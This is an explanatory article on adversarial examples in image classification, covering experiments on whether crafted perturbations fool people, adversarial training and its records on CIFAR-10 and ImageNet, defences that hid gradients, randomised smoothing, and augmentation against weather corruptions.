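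The geometric explanation still needs an experiment that shrinks the sets directly. Researchers could penalise a network for being confident about noise-like pictures, without training it on perturbed photographs, and then measure its robust accuracy with AutoAttack. If the sets' dimension fell but the network was just as easy to fool, high dimension would be a symptom of the vulnerability and not its cause.

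## Do people make the same mistakes?

Tests of classifiers usually treat a person's answer as the correct one. This only makes sense if the altered pictures don't mislead people too. Crafted perturbations influence people, but usually so weakly that it takes hundreds of participants to measure the effect. But larger perturbations crafted on networks with adversarial training can change what people see.

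### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so researchers have to design a perturbation using networks and hope that it also fools people. Elsayed and colleagues designed theirs to fool ten networks at once, since a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. To some of the networks they also added a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, about 36 times as much as in the panda picture. People could see the change but could still recognise the object if they had enough time.

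Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast noise. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". With so little time, people make some mistakes even on clean pictures, which makes a small additional effect easier to detect.

Any added pattern might make a picture harder to read, so the researchers also showed people pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. This keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The effect on networks was far larger. Two networks that the researchers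 hadn't used to craft the perturbations labelled only 6% to 17% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with at least 96% of the clean ones, according to Elsayed and colleagues' slides from September 2018.

In another test, both answers were wrong. For example, people saw a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the perturbation's target label more than half the time. Poor picture quality alone wouldn't push people towards one particular wrong answer.

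It is less clear how much the short exposure mattered. The slides show a spider that four of six people called a snake after a glimpse, while none of 13 people did so with more time, but this is only one picture. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, and people still got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of those with the perturbation upside down. They suggest that the perturbation may have obscured details that distinguish cats from dogs. If so, that could also explain some of the original effect.

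### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, limiting the change to each pixel value to between 2 and 16 out of 255, and set no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like a particular object. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments.

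With a budget of 2, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to craft the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget. Averaged over all four budgets, they chose the favoured picture about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the experiment.

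Each experiment had a weakness that another one addressed. People comparing two versions of a cat picture might simply choose the sharper one. But in the omelette experiment, people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so sharpness can't explain that result. The question was odd, though, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

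A result of 52% is a much weaker effect than a classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon. If people detected the hint of a cat on only 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would still make the matching choice 52% of the time, because half of their guesses would match. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), by two of the researchers, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

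The side-by-side question also lets people answer without comparing the wrong label with the right one. Suppose a person's visual system has 10 units of evidence for "panda" in both pictures, none for "gibbon" in the first and 0.1 in the second. The person has a slight reason to choose the second picture when asked which looks more like a gibbon, but would still say "panda" both times when asked to name the animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name the object in single pictures, people made relatively few mistakes, even with a budget of 16.

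The answers offered in an experiment can also make people and networks look more alike than they are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a network's label for strange pictures, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, finding that agreement varied greatly from person to person and from picture to picture, and dropped to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the available answers. If the only options are "school bus" and "teapot", for instance, yellow and black stripes are enough to suggest the bus.

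### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced a much stronger effect by switching to adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to craft the perturbations. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

The researchers measured perturbations by their L2 length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At a length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular new animal, people named it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same length made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had hardly any effect on people.

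A length of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 out of 255. It is about 22 times the length of the panda's perturbation, which was about 1.4 if GoogLeNet's scale ran from −1 to 1. But it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Random noise of the same length raises people's error rate only slightly, from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the paper.

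With perturbations of length 20, people's answers changed about as often when they saw a picture for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200. The method also worked on pictures from outside ImageNet, including photographs from social media, where people named the intended animal 55% of the time.

It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original picture. But if someone alters a photograph of a dog until most people see a bird, "bird" may be the better label. The study shows that a picture of one animal can be surprisingly close to a picture that people recognise as another, and that adversarial training makes a network useful for finding such pictures. It doesn't show that people share the panda failure, in which the label changes although the picture looks the same.

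*L-WISE* (2024) describes a training programme that uses such a network to choose easier pictures first and exaggerate the features that distinguish categories. Learners finished the training sooner and were more accurate on unaltered pictures afterwards. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to shift activity at chosen sites in the brains of macaque monkeys (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

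### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

A perturbation can transfer even if a network's categories only partly match people's, so these results don't establish that adversarial training gives networks roughly human categories. A stricter test is to find pictures that two networks classify differently and ask people which answer is right. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte call such pictures "controversial stimuli", and explain in *Controversial stimuli* (2019) that people can't agree with both networks, so every answer counts against at least one of them.

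Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied this test to four leading ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training. Earlier work had searched for controversial pictures by changing pixels directly, and when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the results. Reznik and colleagues instead used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers and a mixture of two classes into a picture. They assigned each of two networks a different label, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for a picture *x* that made this quantity as small as possible:

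$$-\log P_1(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log P_2(\text{race car} \mid x)$$

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two networks' confidences in their assigned labels. The sum is about 0.2 if both are 90%, and about 2.4 if one is 90% and the other 10%. A low value therefore requires both networks to have high confidence in different labels. The search tried 22 candidates per round and used the best to guide the next, for up to 500 rounds. It needed only the networks' outputs, so hiding a network's gradients would not have prevented the search from working.

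The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes give 56 ways to assign two different labels to a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial pictures for each combination of network pair and labels, 1,008 in total. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, so ten people judged each one. They chose between the two networks' labels, without a time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

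The table shows how often each network's answer matched an individual person's choice on the pictures made to expose that network. Robust accuracy is the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs altered by AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Match with people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
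| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

The majority answer of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, much better than the networks did. The networks did no better on clear cases. When all ten people agreed, the networks matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a person was certain, the networks matched that person's choice 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of the other people matched it about 93% of the time.

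The four scores have to average 50%, because on every picture two networks give opposite answers and a person's choice matches exactly one of them. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices on its own pictures. No network came close to that with real people.

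The networks' confidence contained a little more information. The researchers calculated a score that gives more weight to choices where the person or the network was more confident. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The other two networks' scores could have been due to chance.

Networks agreed with people more often on pictures that weren't made to target them. On pictures made to expose the other three, each of the four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which had no part in making or choosing the pictures, matched them 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people who saw the same picture gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Much of the failure in the table was therefore specific to the targeted networks,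 but the 17 other networks still averaged 14 points below the agreement between people.

The researchers selected every picture for disagreement, so these percentages don't estimate how often networks and people agree on ordinary photographs. The selection affects the 17 additional networks too, because they were trained for the same kind of robustness as the targeted ones and may share some of the weaknesses that the search exploited. The comparison also favours people, since nobody searched for pictures that would mislead a particular person.

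The study doesn't contradict Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable within a small distance of each training picture, but it doesn't directly determine the borders between categories further away. The generated pictures lie outside those small regions. A network can therefore be sensitive to many of the same changes as people and still have a different border between "lion" and "race car".

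### Human vision as the standard

Testers usually give an adversarial example the label that people gave the clean picture. Veerabadran and colleagues' results support this rule for perturbations of up to 16 out of 255, at least those crafted on ordinary networks. The rule doesn't hold for the larger changes that Gaziv and colleagues made. If most people no longer see a dog, a classifier that stops answering "dog" hasn't clearly failed, so testers need to ask people to label the altered picture.

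People may also be less resistant to tiny perturbations than they appear. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent resistance. Feedback connections in the brain, which their networks lacked, may make people truly robust, or people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations crafted on networks don't exploit. Every test on people so far has been a transfer attack, which uses perturbations crafted on networks, so human accuracy in these experiments is only an upper limit on human robustness. Any estimate of a human ceiling on robust accuracy may be too high for the same reason.

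On unclear pictures, a fair target is for a classifier to agree with people as often as two people agree with each other, which was 81.3% of the time in Reznik and colleagues' study. Robust accuracy isn't a substitute for measuring how often a classifier agrees with people. Among the 17 additional networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't match people's choices significantly more often, although a sample of 17 could easily miss a moderate relationship.

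## How well do defences against crafted perturbations work?

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures perturbed to fool it as it learns. On CIFAR-10, the best networks trained this way correctly label about three quarters of the test pictures under the standard attacks, up from less than half in 2017. Many other defences seemed to work at first but failed against more careful attacks.

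### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here *S* is the set of all perturbations within the budget. The inner part is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss *L* for a picture *x* with the correct label *y*. The outer part is the developer's problem, which is to find weights θ that keep even this worst loss low. If the loss stayed low enough at the true maximum, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on those pictures. Nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so the researchers approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Training then repeats four steps:

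1. Take a small batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Run several steps of PGD on each picture, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The program has to craft new perturbations every time, because the old ones were aimed at weights that have since changed.

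The fourth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although an attacker would respond to the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If the perturbation is the worst one, a tiny change to the weights changes the worst-case loss at the same rate as the loss on that perturbed picture. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so the justification is also approximate.

Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. An ordinary network only has to separate the training pictures from each other, while a robust one also has to keep its decision boundary out of a small box around each picture, which takes a more complicated boundary.

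Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack, the common choice for CIFAR-10, makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have improved for a budget of 8/255. Wu, Song and colleagues reported the 2025 result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, and the other figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard.

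| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Trained with extra unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, also with extra pictures | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Trained with 50 million generated pictures | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million generated pictures | 93.7% | 73.7% |
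| 2025 | Wu and colleagues, vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

As of December 2026, the 2025 figure appears to be the highest published result that no later attack has lowered. The leaderboard doesn't list it and still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. A 2024 method called MeanSparse used to lead with 75.28%. *VanillaBench* still quotes that figure, but a stronger attack has since lowered it to 73.10%.

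Wu and colleagues' gain came largely from more training. A smaller version of their vision transformer, with a third as many weights as the 2023 network and a similar amount of training, scored only slightly higher, at 71.3%. A larger version trained five times as long scored 75.0%.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest accuracy under attack is 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for a vision transformer with about a billion weights, trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. The best earlier network in its comparison scored 59.6%. RobustBench doesn't rank this network first; according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top ImageNet entry is a Swin-L network, which has a different design. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores aren't directly comparable,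 because the ImageNet budget is half as large and the task has 100 times as many labels.

Wang and colleagues made training on this scale feasible by doing most of it on shrunken pictures with a weak attack of one or two steps, then finishing with a much shorter stage on full-sized pictures with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, halving the pictures' width and height in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two percentage points. Training the final network still took about 12 times as much computation as training the earlier best, but it would have taken about 250 times as much without these shortcuts.

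Enlarging the network did little for robustness unless the number of training pictures grew too. Going from a large to a very large network added 0.2 points of robust accuracy when training used only ImageNet's 1.28 million standard pictures. The same change added 2.2 points with ten times as many pictures and longer training.

### More pictures, most of them generated

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, which is too few for prolonged adversarial training. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on those pictures, but its robust accuracy on new ones soon starts to fall, a problem known as robust overfitting. Developers now avoid this by generating more training pictures with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step.

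Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated pictures in one vision transformer's training data. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a slightly weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training only on generated pictures worked far better than training only on real ones, because there were 50 million generated pictures. The generator had learned from the real CIFAR-10 pictures, so the improvement didn't require any new photographs.

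Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what the generator has learned internally. They train a classifier on perturbed pictures and also train it to make its internal numbers resemble those that a diffusion model computes for the unperturbed picture with a little random noise added. This raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0% for a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated pictures, and from 55.3% to 57.7% for another network trained without any. The gains are modest, but accuracy on unperturbed pictures also rose in all of their main comparisons.

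A control experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same type that had learned to classify noisy pictures. Robust accuracy was 62.6% with this network, 64.1% with the diffusion model and 63.4% with neither. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to matter, since it isn't enough for the guiding network to have seen noise.

Researchers disagree about why training on generated pictures makes networks more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic pictures produce more robust networks. Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main reason, because generated pictures are also easier to classify than real ones.

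More data helps much less without adversarial training, at least against a broader set of changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models on changes such as coloured masks, pasted objects, artistic styles and common corruptions. A tenfold increase in training pictures was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the share of pictures that fooled a model, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Models with more training data also tended to be larger, so these two effects partly overlap. None of the attacks used the model's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about the perturbations in the tables above.

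### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but *E* stays the same. *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the generated pictures are, so less realistic pictures result in a higher minimum loss. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets of generated pictures that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

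It also showed that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more pictures, scored 71.6%, compared with the record holder's 70.7%.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than the researchers' best network used, so the prediction extrapolates very far beyond the data. It also covers only one family of networks, the WideResNets, and Wu and colleagues have since done better with a different family.

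The researchers think the ceiling exists because some altered pictures no longer match their labels. Their best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions of those pictures. The people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%.

The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid pictures from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

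If people got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive but could be partly luck. The human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and it depends on which network the attack targeted. Attacking a more robust network might make more pictures invalid, which would lower the human score. Still, to get a perfect score on this test, a network would have to give the original label to pictures in which people no longer see the object.

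### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would score. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for the 186 networks on RobustBench in July 2026. The table shows how many percentage points their average clean accuracy falls below each of three baselines. The last column compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

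| Test and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Behind the best | Behind the median | Behind a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its large gap is consistent with its low robust accuracy, which is 42.7% for the top-ranked network on RobustBench.

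The comparison with the best ordinary network shows how much accuracy a buyer would gain by choosing the most accurate available alternative. But that gap reflects differences in design and training data as well as the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The last column comes closer to isolating that loss, though about half of the matches are approximate because no one had published the exact design's accuracy on unaltered pictures. With exact matches only, the gap is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and changes by about half a point or less on the other tests.

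The averages also include many old networks. For the ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the gap to the best ordinary network is 5.9 points instead of 12.0. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network, which isn't among the 186, has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, 7.1 points below the best ordinary score but 1.3 points above the median. It was trained on over a billion pictures, so its score doesn't show that it became robust without losing accuracy.

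Developers can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. A common training loss, called TRADES, adds two parts:

$$\text{loss on the clean picture} + \beta \times \text{change in the output under attack}$$

A larger β puts more weight on giving the same answer to the clean and perturbed pictures. Wu and colleagues tried values from 2 to 6 with a vision transformer. Raising β lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. For an earlier WideResNet, however, a β of 5 had worked best.

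Another option is to combine a robust network with an accurate ordinary one. One such pair on RobustBench has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading single network's, but its robust accuracy is 4.0 points lower.

Defences could do more harm to CLIP, which matches pictures with text, than to other classifiers, because they could weaken it on tasks it never specifically trained for. Developers usually make CLIP robust by training the finished model further on perturbed pictures. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that provide this robustness by moving them, one after another, from a robust CLIP model into an ordinary one. On a collection of everyday objects, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the first layer alone raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Adding part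 of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

The robust first layer acts partly as a blur filter, letting through broad shapes and weakening fine detail. The later layers had adapted to ImageNet, the image collection used for the extra training, and moving them too reduced both clean and robust accuracy on flowers. The researchers therefore left CLIP's weights unchanged and altered only how it processes a picture at the start. Averaged over 16 collections, clean accuracy was 10.8 points higher and robust accuracy 4.4 points higher than with a standard method of further training.

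### Defences that hid the gradient

Many failed defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the network. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD gets stuck. But a perturbation that pushes many values across a rounding threshold can still change the label.

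Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018. They examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Different ways of hiding the gradient call for different attacks:

- If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker can simply pretend that the step does nothing.
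- If the defence makes random changes to the picture, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as the makers of the rifle-like turtle did with random views.
- If the gradient is too small or unstable to use, the attacker can change the loss, craft the perturbation on a similar network, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

RobustBench records how well some defences withstood crafted perturbations. Each row of the table shows an adversarially trained network to which researchers added a component meant to make it more robust.

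| Added component and test | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, 2024 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

MeanSparse removes small variations inside a network by replacing values near the average with the average. This flattens the gradient much as rounding does, so the stronger attack used a smooth approximation. The neural ODE block processes the picture by solving an equation, and testers attacked it with perturbations crafted on the original network. In all four cases, robust accuracy was lower than without the added defence. AutoAttack had overestimated the robust accuracy of these defences by two to seven points.

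Defences without adversarial training have often lost far more accuracy. Four networks from 2019 and 2020 that their developers had presented as robust are near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking, with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.4%.

A more recent example is Ensemble everything everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines answers from several of the network's layers. Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr found that the randomness and the method of combining answers had hidden the gradient. Their attacks reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to well under 20%.

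Diffusion models have had similar trouble as a direct defence. Some developers use one to clean a picture before classification, hoping to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Huang and colleagues note that these methods are slow and that attacks designed to handle their randomness have got past them. Diffusion models have been much more useful for generating training pictures.

### A guarantee from random noise

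Randomised smoothing also uses random noise, but it comes with a proof that no attack within a certain distance can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact distance in 2019. The method classifies many copies of a picture, each with different noise added to its pixel values, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the network labels a share *p* of all possible noisy copies "panda", where *p* is more than half. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original picture, every noisy copy shifts by δ, and the share labelled "panda" may fall. The guarantee depends on the furthest it could fall for any network that starts with the share *p*.

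The worst network for the defender would put its "panda" region where the attacker's move does the most harm. Moving the cloud makes pictures on the far side, in the direction of δ, more likely, and pictures on the near side less likely. The ratio between the new and old likelihood of a noisy picture *z* is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{|\delta|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

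This ratio depends only on how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The "panda" region therefore loses the most when it contains the pictures with the lowest ratios. These are all the pictures on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed so that the region holds a share *p* of the original cloud.

The problem now has only one dimension. Let Φ(*t*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original picture. After the cloud has moved by |δ|, the share labelled "panda" is

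$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

As long as this is above one half, "panda" remains the most common label. Φ is exactly one half at zero, so the answer can't change if

$$|\delta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the guaranteed L2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the share of "panda" labels from 90% to about 75% at worst. One of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. The proof holds for any network and any attack method, so hidden gradients can't weaken it.

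The radius is small for large pictures, however. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length

$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

This is more than nine times the guaranteed radius. If the attacker changes all the values equally, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only about 0.4 out of 255 per value. It also wouldn't cover the panda's perturbation, which had a length of about 1.4. Covering that would require at least 99.7% of the noisy copies to have the same label.

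More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. To reach 6.1 with *p* = 0.9, σ would have to be about 4.7, nearly five times the full range from black to white. Raising *p* doesn't help enough, because a tester can try only a limited number of noisy copies. If a network gives the same label to all 100,000 random copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.9.

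Other certified methods prove robustness directly for an L∞ budget. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2% and scores 32.6% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7%.

### Budgets the network didn't train for

Adversarial training against one set of perturbations also gives a network some protection against others. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. They also tested these networks against L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 75, where L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

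| Network | L∞ 4/255 | L2 2 | L1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same design, tested on larger pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest network | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

A change that uses a full L2 budget of 2 is only a third as long as one that shifts every value by 4/255, yet the first network does worse against it. L∞ training does not include the large changes to individual values that the other two budgets allow. The L2 budget is enough to move four values across their whole range, and the L1 budget is enough to move 75.

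The jump between the first two rows is probably due to picture size. A larger picture has more values, so a perturbation with the same total length is weaker relative to the picture. The second row is the fairer comparison for Wang and colleagues' network, which also finished its training on larger pictures. The network still improves on that row by about 14 points for L2 and 13 for L1.

Huang and colleagues report that the 2023 network trained against L∞ changes of 8/255 scores 69.8% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Wu and colleagues' network trained for that L2 budget scores 86.1%, although part of the difference comes from its newer design and longer training. Progress on one budget also doesn't always carry over to another. A modified version of the 2023 network gained 0.4 points on the L∞ test but lost 1.1 on the L2 test.

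Defences against larger, visible changes have the same limits. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent coloured patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns of other shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six people who labelled photographs covered with one of these patterns averaged above 93% accuracy, even when the pattern was strongest.

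## What reduces errors in snow, and does it also help against crafted noise?

Training on pictures of bad weather helped with snowy traffic signs, but networks often learn to handle only the kinds of damage they train on. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that a network trained on some kinds of blur can still fail on others. Nobody can collect pictures of every kind of weather in advance, so most remedies try to make networks less sensitive to image changes in general.

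### Mixing and repainting the training pictures

Data augmentation means altering training pictures at random while keeping their labels. AugMix does this in three steps:

1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original picture each time, and average the results with random weights.
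3. Blend that average with the original, again with a random weight.

The result is

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\left(w_1 c_1(x) + w_2 c_2(x) + w_3 c_3(x)\right)$$

where *x* is the original picture, each *c* is a chain of operations, the three *w* weights add up to 1, and *m* lies between 0 and 1. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and the blending prevents this.

The program makes two such versions, *x*′ and *x*″, and the training loss becomes

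$$L(p,\,y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p,\, p',\, p'')$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label *y*. In the second term, *p*, *p*′ and *p*″ are the network's confidences for the original and the two altered versions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the three agree and grows as they differ, so the network also learns to give all three versions the same answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes out of training because ImageNet-C tests those. They also tried training on ImageNet pictures that a program had repainted in other styles, which changes texture but mostly keeps shape. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, with corruption errors as percentages of AlexNet's.

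| Training | Clean error rate | Snow | Frost | Fog | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 86 | 81 | 75 | 80.6 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 75 | 72 | 67 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary and repainted pictures | 27.2% | 74 | 75 | 69 | 73.3 |
| AugMix and repainted pictures | 25.2% | 66 | 68 | 63 | 64.9 |

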